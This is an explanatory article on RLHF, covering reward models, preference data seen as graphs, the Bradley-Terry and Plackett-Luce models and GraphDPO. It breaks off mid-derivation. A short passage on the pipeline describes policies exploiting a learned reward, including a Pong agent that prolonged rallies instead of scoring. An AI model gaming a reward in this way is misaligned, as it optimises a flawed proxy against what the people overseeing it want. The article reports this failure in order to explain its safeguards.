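# Pairwise preference data as a graph and the Bradley-Terry model in reinforcement learning from human feedback

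## How pairwise judgements become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Usually, people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second neural network learns to predict their picks by giving each answer a score, and these scores then serve as the reward in a further round of training. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from the 1950s, links the picks to the scores by assuming that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores.

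A language model takes a text called the prompt, x, and produces a text called the response, y. It assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, and its rule for choosing what to do is called a policy. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and π(y | x) is the probability that it answers x with y. A second network, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response together and returns a single number, the score r(x, y), which should be higher for responses that people would like more.

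### The pipeline

OpenAI's InstructGPT models are the standard example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which had learned to continue internet text but had learned little about following instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and collected written demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. They then trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations with supervised learning to produce the starting model for all the later stages.

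To collect comparisons, the team then sampled four to nine responses from its own models for each of about 33,000 prompts and asked a contractor to rank them. A ranking of K responses orders every pair, so each ranking yielded K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, or between 6 and 36.

To build the reward model, the team took the supervised model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into words, and trained it to output a single number. Training raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, and the difference between two responses' scores represents the log-odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. When the team split its raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, the reward models predicted 69.6% of the unseen raters' choices, against 72.4% for raters whose judgements were in the training data. The raters agreed with each other 72.6% of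 the time, so the reward models predicted an unseen rater's choices nearly as well as another rater would have.

Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The policy responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. People judge no responses at this stage, and the 31,000 prompts that the team used for it had no human labels. The reward model is used because a policy needs far more feedback than people could give one response at a time.

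Unrestrained, this last step tends to go wrong. The reward model is an estimate, and it is dependable only near the kind of response that raters actually compared. A policy that climbs the score without limit can end up with responses that score high for reasons no rater would endorse. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which we can write π₀. The policy maximises the average of

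r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

over prompts and over its own responses. Averaged in this way, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when they agree, and it grows as the policy puts weight on responses that the starting model would hardly ever have produced. The constant β sets the price of drifting.

The best policy under this objective has an exact form, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference training, give as

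π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideally, then, RLHF reweights the starting model and does nothing else. Take two responses that the starting model produces equally often, with a score gap of 1 between them. At β = 0.5 the ideal policy produces the better one about 7 times as often as the other. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and with no penalty at all the policy settles on the top-scoring response and never produces anything else. Small errors in the scores matter a great deal when β is small.

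InstructGPT did well on the measure it was trained for, human preference. Raters preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the training fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values more broadly.

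### Why people compare and do not grade

A comparison carries less information than a score out of ten. It yields at most one bit, so a rater who finds A far better than B leaves the same record as one who finds it slightly better. But people do not share a scale for scoring, and one person's scale may shift over a day. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human judgements to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. They say they asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing than when scoring.

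That observation is based on experience. The same paper also describes a controlled test of a slightly different question, whether training works better with comparisons or with the true numerical scores when a program supplies them instead of a person. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that a network had trouble fitting them. On the Atari games, neither had a consistent advantage. So comparisons are sometimes easier for a neural network to fit, as well as easier for people to give.

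Comparisons also have an advantage over demonstrations, because people can judge which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. Lambert makes this point in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture in his course on RLHF, where he has his audience choose between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, a task with no answer key. A plain choice doesn't record how much better one response is, so some collection schemes ask for that too. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other. According to Lambert, though, developers mostly reduce such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

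### From psychology to language models

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone used comparisons to measure qualities that no instrument can, such as how heavy an object feels or how extreme an opinion a sentence expresses. He asked people which of two items had more of the quality and built a scale from their answers.

Two years later Ernst Zermelo, a logician better known for the axioms of set theory, took up the ranking of chess players. He gave each player a positive number, a *Spielstärke* or "playing strength", and made each player's chance of winning a game proportional to it. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised the same model in 1952, and it is now named after them. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists psychometrics, the study of voting and sports analytics among the fields that have used it since. The Elo rating system in chess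 is closely related, and uses the difference in points between two players to give the odds of the game.

Christiano and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry model to deep reinforcement learning. Their raters watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and for each pair they picked one clip, called the two equal or declared them impossible to compare. They typically took three to five seconds to answer. A neural network trained on these answers assigned a reward to each moment of a clip, and the sum of these rewards served as the clip's strength in the Bradley-Terry model. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks, without access to the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. Perhaps the most persuasive result is a simulated one-legged robot that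 learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

The same experiments showed how a learned reward can fail. When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, the policy later reached situations that the comparisons did not cover. In Pong, a table-tennis game, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. The team concluded that people have to keep judging while the policy learns.

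Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 and Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 then applied the method to language models, training them to continue a text in a given style and to write summaries. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to the open-ended requests that customers were sending to OpenAI.

### Comparisons in current post-training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the same comparisons without a separate reward model. As Raheja and Pochhi explain, it rearranges the formula for π* above to express the score in terms of the policy, so that β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) takes the place of the score.

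Other sources of reward are now used alongside human preference. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes two of them from RLHF. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the response, for instance by comparing the solution of a mathematics problem with a known answer. With rubrics, a language model judges the response against a list of explicit criteria, and its verdicts are combined into one number. There are also generative reward models, which write a judgement in words, whereas older reward models return only a score.

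It is hard to tell how much room this leaves for the pairwise reward model, because laboratories publish little on the subject. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) covers two models with different recipes. The larger, Super, went through supervised training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and RLHF. The smaller, Lightning, had only the first two. So a major developer still trains on human preferences in late 2026, though not for every model. But the term RLHF means only that the training signal comes from human feedback, which could reach the model through different kinds of reward model.

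DeepSeek seems to have moved further from the InstructGPT pattern in how it rewards tasks that are hard to verify. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek reports using rubric-guided data and a generative reward model for such tasks in DeepSeek-V4. The survey also finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, but warns that developers often document these practices only in part.

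Several newer judges replace the plain reward model but still learn from pairwise comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to judge two responses by it, and both earn reward when the verdict matches the recorded preference. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) has its judge score one response at a time, but still trains the judge so that the scores recover the order people chose. The judge in *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares two responses when it is applied, using criteria adapted to the case, and a separate step aggregates the verdicts.

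The older design, the pairwise reward model, is still in wide use. Lambert writes in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the Bradley-Terry reward model is the most common kind and that generative ones tend to score lower on reward-model benchmarks. The work he cites on generative models dates from 2024 and 2025, so the ordering may have changed. He says in a 2026 lecture that "almost everyone" trains on pairwise rankings, but he means everyone who trains on preferences, a smaller group than everyone who does post-training. This evidence suggests that the pairwise reward model has become one source of reward among several, still common for judging matters of taste but of little use where a program can check the answer.

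Developers also use comparisons to evaluate finished models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares two ways of searching for information on 196 easy factual questions and reports 110 wins for the newer method, 43 for the older and 43 ties. Public leaderboards compare whole models in a similar way, and Fang and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry model as the baseline for ranking those models.

Each of these uses converts pairwise judgements into numerical scores. Whether the scores are meaningful depends on the structure of the comparisons as a whole and on the probability model used to compute the scores.

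## Preference data as a graph

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt x, two responses to it and a label that gives the rater's preference. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) defines the label as a number δ, the degree to which the rater prefers the first response to the second. In practice, raters usually give a whole number on a short scale or just pick the response they prefer, and the paper treats both as rounded versions of δ.

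The list can be turned into a graph in which each node is a prompt together with one response, and each record is an arrow from the winner to the loser. The node includes the prompt because the same response may answer one question well and another badly. If several raters judge the same pair, there are several arrows between the two nodes, and some may point the opposite way. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so no arrow connects responses to different prompts. The graph of a dataset with 10,000 prompts therefore has at least 10,000 separate pieces.

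### A small example

In a small example, one prompt has three responses, A, B and C. Raters compare A with B four times, and A wins three. They compare B with C three times, and B wins two. Nobody compares A with C. As a graph, the responses form a row with B in the middle, and each comparison is an arrow from the winner to the loser. Three arrows run from A to B and one runs back, while two run from B to C and one runs back.

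The same data fit in a matrix of wins, W. The entry in row i and column j is the number of times response i beat response j.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row adds up to a response's wins and each column to its losses. A beat B in three of their four comparisons, but both have three wins because B took part in seven comparisons and A in only four. Counting wins is therefore a poor way to score responses when some are compared more often than others. It also gives a win over a strong response the same weight as a win over a weak one.

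Now suppose that raters later compare A with C four times, and A wins three. The matrix becomes

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

and the row of responses closes into a triangle, with eleven comparisons in all.

### Comparisons, outcomes and order

The phrase "preference graph" can refer to three different objects, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

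The comparison graph has an undirected edge between two responses if anyone compared them, and the edge's weight is the number of comparisons, W_ij + W_ji. In the example, the edge between A and B has weight 4 and the edge between B and C has weight 3. Whoever designs the data collection can fix this graph before any rating begins.

The outcome graph adds the raters' answers to the comparison graph. It has one arrow for each comparison, so arrows in both directions between the same two responses are normal. If A beat B three times and lost once, the outcome graph contains all four arrows. Erasing the arrowheads gives back the comparison graph, but the outcomes can't be recovered from the comparison graph alone, because four comparisons of A and B could have produced five different tallies, from 4–0 to 0–4.

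The third graph represents an order. An arrow from A to B means that A is better than B, not just that A once won. There is at most one arrow between two responses, and the graph is acyclic, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. If there are arrows from A to B and from B to C, there must also be one from A to C, even if nobody compared A with C. An analyst who draws this graph has assumed or concluded that a consistent order exists.

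The third pair in the example shows how these graphs differ. When raters compare A with C, the comparison graph gains a line of weight 4 and the outcome graph gains four arrows. If the analyst takes the majority on each pair, the order graph doesn't change, because it already had an arrow from A to C. If C had won three of those four comparisons, the majorities would have formed a cycle, and no acyclic graph could have included all of them.

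Qiu and colleagues use arrows to show how information passes between scores, not which response won. They enter each comparison as two arrows, one in each direction, because knowing the score of either response tells us something about the score of the other. They also add edges, without needing raters, between responses whose scores a pretrained model would tend to move together.

### The shapes of real datasets

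Collecting one pair of responses per prompt produces the most disconnected graph. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations with an assistant, was collected this way. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two possible responses at every step. Each step has a longer conversation as its prompt than the last, so its two responses are new nodes. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which trained reward models on the data, gives its size as 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The graph therefore has about 86,000 edges that share no nodes, each with one judgement, and every response has either won or lost its only comparison. A reward model can learn from such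 data only because one network scores all the responses.

The arrows mean different things in the two halves of this dataset. In the helpfulness half, workers picked the better response. In the harmlessness half, they were trying to provoke the model into bad behaviour, and Bai and colleagues told them to pick the more harmful response. Training a harmless assistant on those raw choices therefore requires reversing the arrows first. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that workers picked the more harmless response, but Bai and colleagues ran the data collection, so their account is more reliable.

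Rankings give a much denser graph, as in the InstructGPT data of Ouyang and colleagues. If a contractor puts all the responses to a prompt in strict order, every pair of responses gets an edge, and the prompt has a complete graph with 6 to 36 edges. The 33,207 training prompts would then have roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million edges in total. The true number must be lower, because the labelling interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality and the team dropped tied pairs. If two of four responses are tied, five of the six edges remain, and the graph stays connected because each tied response keeps its edges to the other two. A prompt's graph becomes disconnected only if the contractor ties all the responses.

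UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses to each prompt, is at the lower end of that range. It also forms many small graphs, each with up to six edges. The trainer can fit the reward model to all of these edges or keep only one pair from each prompt, which leaves disconnected pairs like those in HH-RLHF.

In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the responses are comments that people wrote on an online forum, and preferences are inferred from votes instead of collected from raters. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that one comment counts as preferred to another only if it has more votes and has not been visible for longer, because older comments have had more time to collect votes. The resulting graph is always acyclic, because if one comment is preferred to a second, and the second to a third, then the first is also preferred to the third.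 If the older of two comments has more votes, there is no edge between them.

Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors put a question to two language models and vote for the better answer. In its graph, each node is a whole model. Fang and colleagues describe the aim of such comparisons as giving each model one score that summarises its performance across prompts. A hundred models form only 4,950 pairs, so many votes fall on the same edges and the weights grow large, whereas in HH-RLHF every weight is 1. However, the graph doesn't record the prompts. A model that writes good code and bad poetry is a single node, and its win rate depends on what visitors ask.

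The same judgement can be an edge in both kinds of graph, connecting two responses in one and the two models that wrote them in the other. Bai and colleagues used crowdworkers' choices between responses to train reward models, and they also used crowdworkers' preferences to compute ratings for language models.

Designers can also choose how often to reuse a response. Qiu and colleagues compare two ways of collecting pairs for one prompt. In the first, a language model writes two new responses for each comparison, so two comparisons rarely share a response. In the second, the model first writes a fixed pool of responses that branch from shared beginnings, like a tree, and each comparison draws two of them at random. Because the second scheme reuses responses, its edges soon link up.

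### What a ranking adds up to

A ranking of A over B over C becomes three directed edges: A to B, B to C and A to C. A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 edges, which are not independent observations.

The comparisons taken from one ranking depend strongly on each other. Nine responses form 36 pairs, and if each pair could go either way independently, there would be 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible results. A ranking can produce only 9! = 362,880 of them, because all the others contain a cycle. The eight edges between neighbours in the ranking already fix the other 28. So nine ranked responses give 36 training examples but much less evidence than 36 raters who each judged one pair. A mistake or quirk of the one rater can also affect many edges. If the rater accidentally puts the best response last, all eight of its edges point the wrong way.

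Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the comparisons into one large dataset. Each response from a ranking of nine appeared in eight comparisons, so the reward model was updated on the same text eight times in a single pass through the data. It overfitted, learning the peculiarities of the training examples and doing worse on new ones. The team then kept all the comparisons from one prompt together in the same update, with 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons in a batch. The model now had to process each response only once, so processing nine responses was enough for all 36 comparisons, and its accuracy on unseen comparisons improved greatly. The team also averaged the loss over each prompt's comparisons so that a prompt with nine responses would not outweigh one with four.

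Batching prevents the repeated updates, but the loss still treats each pair as if a rater had judged it separately. The Plackett-Luce model, which grew out of work by R. Duncan Luce in 1959 and Robin Plackett in 1975, gives a probability to the ranking as a whole. Write u₁ for the score of the response in first place, u₂ for the second, and so on down to u_K. Then, as Fang and colleagues give it,

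P(ranking) = ∏ⱼ exp(uⱼ) / ( exp(uⱼ) + exp(uⱼ₊₁) + … + exp(u_K) ), for j = 1, …, K − 1.

The formula describes a rater who ranks the responses from best to worst. The rater first picks the best of the K responses, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(u). The rater then picks second place from the remaining K − 1 in the same way, and continues until only one is left. With two responses, the rater picks only once, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

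Suppose that exp(u) is 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. These values are illustrative, not estimates from the running example. Under Plackett-Luce, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is 3/6 for picking A first, times 2/3 for picking B from the remaining two, or 1/3. If three raters each judged a different pair under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that all three choices agreed with that ranking would be 3/5 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 0.30. Calculated this way, the probabilities of the six possible rankings add up to 0.80. The other 0.20 is the probability of the two circular results, which no ranking can produce. Plackett-Luce divides the full probability among the six rankings. The two models still give the same probability for any single pair. For example, the Plackett-Luce probabilities of the three rankings that put A above B add up to 3/5.

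The formula is simple because it assumes Luce's choice axiom, that the odds between two responses do not depend on which others are available. Fang and colleagues mention the standard objection, known as the red bus/blue bus problem. A traveller takes the car half the time and a blue bus half the time. The bus company then paints half of its buses red. Nothing important has changed, but a model that treats red and blue buses as separate options, each as appealing as the car, now predicts that the traveller will take the car only a third of the time. The objection applies here as well, because language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words. A response should not become less likely to rank first merely because a rival answer appears twice.

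### GraphDPO

Many sources of feedback also can't provide a strict ranking. If a program marks eight solutions as right or wrong, there will be ties, and a method that requires a strict order has to break them arbitrarily. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) handles ties by building the acyclic graph into the training objective. Its method, GraphDPO, extends DPO and keeps DPO's score for a response, s = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

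For each prompt, the current policy writes K responses and a program checks them. Responses with the same result form a layer. An arrow runs from each response to every response in a lower layer, and there are no arrows within a layer. In a programming example from Liu and colleagues, two of eight solutions pass all the tests, three pass 60% of them and three pass none. Eight responses make 28 pairs. Seven are ties within a layer, and the other 21 become arrows.

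Solutions that pass the same share of tests go into one layer even if they pass different tests, so the method doesn't distinguish solutions that are equally good from solutions that can't be compared. Across layers, it ranks solutions only by the share of tests they pass, so a program that passes 60% ranks above one that passes 50%, even if the second passes some tests that the first fails.

The loss for response i is

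ℓᵢ = −sᵢ + log Σₖ exp(sₖ),

where the sum runs over i itself and everything below it. This is minus the logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability of picking i first from that set. Responses tied with i don't appear in it, so nothing pushes them apart. The loss for the prompt is the average of ℓᵢ over all responses that have at least one other below them. With one winner and one loser it is the ordinary DPO loss, and with a strict ranking it is the Plackett-Luce loss up to a constant factor. With ties it is generally no longer the probability of any complete outcome, and Liu and colleagues call it a surrogate. It is cheap to compute, because all the responses in a layer share the same set of inferiors and the program needs to add up each layer only once.

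The loss pushes hardest on the worst responses, since they appear in the sums of all the responses above them. Because no arrow points upwards, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between layers widen, and would reach zero only if the gaps were infinite. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the scores, but the team phases it out during training.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, using eight responses per prompt. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MATH-500 contains harder competition problems, and APPS contains programming tasks. The figures are the percentage of correct answers for GSM8K and MATH-500, and the percentage of tests passed for APPS.

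| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 80.89 | 32.80 | 44.22 |
| DPO, best and worst response only | 87.05 | 82.70 | 68.35 |
| PRO, Plackett-Luce with ties broken | 88.82 | 82.30 | 68.84 |
| LiPO, another ranking loss | 89.65 | 85.40 | 68.96 |
| SWEPO, weighted groups | 91.29 | 85.00 | 67.38 |
| GraphDPO | 92.42 | 87.40 | 72.93 |
| GraphDPO with a reference solution on top | 92.75 | 88.87 | 73.76 |

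GraphDPO comes first on all three tests, but the other methods achieve most of the same improvement over the untrained model, and it is not clear that the graph accounts for the rest. On GSM8K and MATH-500, an answer is either right or wrong, so the graph never has more than two layers, and Liu and colleagues attribute the gains there to other features of the loss.

The handling of ties is probably one of those features. In a separate run on GSM8K with only two responses per prompt, GraphDPO reached 88.78% and PRO 86.7%. With two responses, the losses differ only when both answers are right or both are wrong. In those cases PRO still ranks one answer above the other, while GraphDPO skips the pair. Skipping ties alone seems to add about two points, though each figure comes from a single run.

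The evidence for deeper graphs comes from APPS, where GraphDPO has its largest lead. Liu and colleagues sorted 400 prompts by the number of layers that the untrained model's responses formed. The improvement over the untrained model was 16.8 points with two layers, 25.9 with three and 36.2 with four or more. They take this as a sign that the layers themselves help. But the last group has only 13 prompts, and the comparison is with the untrained model rather than a rival method. Any training may help most on prompts where a model gets partial results. The counts also seem inconsistent, because the three groups add up to all 400 prompts, but the paper reports that only 47% of prompts had two or more layers.

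The DPO baseline uses a single pair from each set of eight responses, and no baseline applies the plain pairwise loss to every arrow between layers, which is roughly what Ouyang and colleagues did with their rankings. Without such a baseline, it is hard to tell how much of GraphDPO's gain comes from its new loss and how much from using all the comparisons and leaving out the ties.

All of these labels came from programs, which, unlike people, give the same verdict every time. For the running example, an analyst would have to put A, B and C in three layers and discard the comparisons that B and C won against a response in a higher layer. Liu and colleagues suggest giving uncertain arrows a weight between 0 and 1, but they have not tested this and leave noisy human preferences to future work.

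### What the graph leaves out

Even the outcome graph, which keeps every judgement, omits most of the circumstances, including who the raters were. If A won three of four comparisons with B, the results could come from one person who judged the pair four times and wavered once, or from four people, one of whom will always prefer B. The matrix of wins is the same in both cases, but more data would make the single rater's preference clear, while the four raters would still disagree.

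The graph also omits when each comparison was made. Ouyang and colleagues revised their labelling instructions during the project. They told contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same contractor could therefore prefer a helpful but slightly untruthful response to a cautious one in the first phase and reverse that preference in the second, which would look like inconsistency in the graph.

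A plain arrow also doesn't show how strongly raters prefer one response to another. Repeated comparisons only partly make up for this, since they show how often people prefer a response and not how much. Dropping ties from these comparisons makes close responses look further apart than they are. Suppose raters compare two responses ten times, and the first wins five times, loses once and ties four times. If the analyst drops the ties, its win rate is 5/6, or 83%. If each tie counts as half a win, a convention that Fang and colleagues use, the rate is 70%.

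Finally, the graph doesn't record why two responses were compared. Fang and colleagues point out that the usual statistical analysis assumes the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the quality of the responses. Preference data for language models often break this assumption. For one part of their dataset, Bai and colleagues used rejection sampling, in which a model writes several responses and an earlier reward model selects which ones to show. For another part, they retrained the models roughly every week on the newest feedback. Raters seldom saw responses that the earlier reward model scored low, so if those scores were wrong, the graph has few edges that could reveal the mistake.

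## The Bradley-Terry probability and the logistic distribution behind it

A graph of comparisons records who won, but scores require an assumption about how quality affects the chance of winning. The Bradley-Terry model gives every response a positive number γ, its strength. The probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins three comparisons out of four on average. Strengths of 300 and 100 give the same result, because only the ratio matters. The ratio of the strengths, γ_A/γ_B, is the odds of A winning, or the probability that it wins divided by the probability that it loses.

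A strength has to be positive, but a neural network can output any real number, so reward models work with the logarithm of the strength. This is the score, u = log γ. Writing exp(u) for γ, and then dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(u_A), gives the second form of the model:

P(A beats B) = exp(u_A) / ( exp(u_A) + exp(u_B) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)) ) = σ(u_A − u_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, and the score gap u_A − u_B is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7 but adds less and less to the probability, which never reaches 100%.

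InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair of responses had the same reward gap and the raters judged independently, this rate would imply a gap of about 1.6. Each rater would pick the better response 84% of the time, so two raters would both be right in 70% of cases and both wrong in 3%.

### Odds multiply along a path

In the running example, A won three of four comparisons with B, and B won two of three with C. If we treat these win rates as the true probabilities, the odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 for A, B and C reproduce both, and they imply odds of 6 to 1 for A against C, or a probability of 86%, even if nobody has compared the two. The score gaps are log 3 = 1.10 between A and B and log 2 = 0.69 between B and C, which add up to log 6 = 1.79 between A and C.

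When raters compared A with C, A won three times out of four (75%). This is not evidence against the model, because a response with a true win rate of 86% loses at least one of four comparisons 46% of the time.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this rule to I. J. Good, who showed in 1955 that, conversely, the probabilities must have the Bradley-Terry form if odds multiply along every path. We can see why by taking any response as a reference and defining every other response's score as its log-odds of beating the reference. The rule then makes the log-odds of A over B equal to the difference between their scores.

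Hamilton and colleagues also describe a 1983 argument by Thomas Jech. Suppose a judge can compare A and C only through B, and gives a verdict only when B falls between them. A beats B and B beats C with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and the judge then ranks A above C. B beats A and C beats B with probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, and the judge then ranks C above A. In the other 5/12 of cases the judge gives no verdict. The verdicts favour A by 6 to 1, exactly as in the model, though the argument depends on discarding the undecided cases. Jech believed he had found the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues find a little bold.

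Individual judgements can still form a circle under the rule. With strengths of 6, 2 and 1, raters produce the circle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" with probability 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/7 = 1/14. The opposite circle has probability 6/7 × 1/3 × 1/4, which is also 1/14. The two directions are always equally likely under Bradley-Terry, which is another way of stating that odds multiply.

### Where the formula comes from

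Why should people's judgements follow such a rule? Several quite different assumptions lead to the same formula.

**Luce's choice axiom.** The axiom behind the Plackett-Luce model, that the odds between two options don't depend on which others are available, also gives Bradley-Terry. Let T be the full set of options and S a smaller set taken from it. As an equation, the axiom is

P(A chosen from S) = P(A chosen from T) / Σₖ P(k chosen from T),

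where the sum runs over the options in S. With strengths of 6, 2 and 1, a rater picking the best of three responses chooses A with probability 6/9, B with 2/9 and C with 1/9. Without C, the shares become 6/8 and 2/8, so A beats B three times out of four. In general, the probabilities of choice from the full set serve as the strengths, and a set S with two members gives Bradley-Terry.

Luce defended the axiom for simple decisions, arguing that people may narrow their options in stages but that the stages shouldn't affect the final probabilities. He accepted that for complex choices the result probably does depend on how people group the options. Choosing between two long answers to a medical question looks more like a complex choice.

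**Noise in perceived quality.** Thurstone's account of comparison, which he called a discriminal process, is closer to what a rater might experience. Each response has a true score u, but the rater perceives a noisy version, X = u + noise, and picks the response with the higher X. The noise is drawn anew for each comparison, and the formula for the probability of preferring one response depends on the noise's distribution.

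Suppose the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that X is at most x is then exp(−exp(u − x)), and its derivative, exp(u − x) · exp(−exp(u − x)), is the density. To find the probability that A feels better than B, take the density of X_A at each value x, multiply it by the probability that X_B is lower, and integrate:

P(X_A > X_B) = ∫ exp(u_A − x) · exp(−exp(u_A − x)) · exp(−exp(u_B − x)) dx

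Since γ = exp(u), the two double exponentials combine into exp(−(γ_A + γ_B) exp(−x)). Substituting t = exp(−x) then leaves

P(X_A > X_B) = γ_A ∫₀^∞ exp(−(γ_A + γ_B) t) dt = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B).

The same integral gives the distribution of the felt difference, X_A − X_B. Adding a constant z to X_B raises B's score by z, so A still feels better, meaning X_A − X_B exceeds z, with probability σ(u_A − u_B − z). The felt difference is therefore at most z with probability σ(z − (u_A − u_B)), so it follows a logistic distribution centred on the score gap u_A − u_B.

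This derivation assumes that the noise is independent between the two responses and has the same spread for every response. Hamilton and colleagues credit the usual rationale for Gumbel noise to Thompson and Singh, who in 1967 treated a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. The sensation often follows a Gumbel distribution if the strongest stimulus determines it, and a normal distribution if the stimuli average out. Neither explanation has much to do with reading two answers to a question. Exponentially distributed sensations, with the strengths as their means, also lead to Bradley-Terry, so a good fit to pairwise data is not evidence that the noise is Gumbel. Fang and colleagues note that with more than two responses, independent Gumbel noise gives the Plackett-Luce model for the whole ranking.

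The Bradley-Terry probability can also be derived from the Rasch model, which statisticians use for school tests. In this derivation, a rater judges each response alone and approves it with probability σ(u − d), where u is the response's score and d is the rater's strictness. If we keep only the cases in which the rater approves one response of a pair and rejects the other, the strictness cancels out of the odds. For example, if A has a score of 1 and B a score of 0, a rater with strictness 2 approves only A 24% of the time and only B 9% of the time. For a rater with strictness 0, the figures are 37% and 13%. Before rounding, both ratios are about 2.7, the Bradley-Terry odds for a gap of 1. This supports the usual reason for collecting comparisons, that raters don't share a scale, but it assumes that raters differ only in strictness and would otherwise agree on the scores.

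Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome by setting its log-odds equal to a weighted sum of inputs. Bradley-Terry has this form if each comparison is written as a vector with +1 for the first response, −1 for the second and 0 for all others, and the scores are the weights. In the running example, A against B is (1, −1, 0), B against C is (0, 1, −1) and A against C is (1, 0, −1). The last vector is the sum of the other two, so the log-odds for A against C are the sum of the log-odds for the other two comparisons.

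This restates the model more than it justifies it, because the analyst has assumed that log-odds are differences between scores. It is useful mainly because it makes the model easy to extend. In sports, analysts add an input for playing at home. A similar input could measure a rater's tendency to pick whichever answer appears first on the screen.

**Maximum entropy.** Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For a comparison with probability p it is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most uncertain probabilities that still match certain known facts. Here the facts are each response's total number of wins, given who met whom. If raters compared responses i and j m_ij times, the probabilities have to satisfy

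Σⱼ m_ij p_ij = number of wins of response i, for every i.

In the running example after the third pair is added, A has six wins, so 4p_AB + 4p_AC must equal 6. The observed win rates on the three pairs satisfy all such conditions, but so do many other combinations, and entropy picks one. *To stay discovered* (2018) sets out the calculation for a tournament in which every pair meets once, and credits it to Harry Joe. It gives each response's condition a multiplier λ and looks for the point where a small change in any probability no longer raises the entropy. For A and B, this requires

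−log p_AB + log(1 − p_AB) + λ_A − λ_B = 0.

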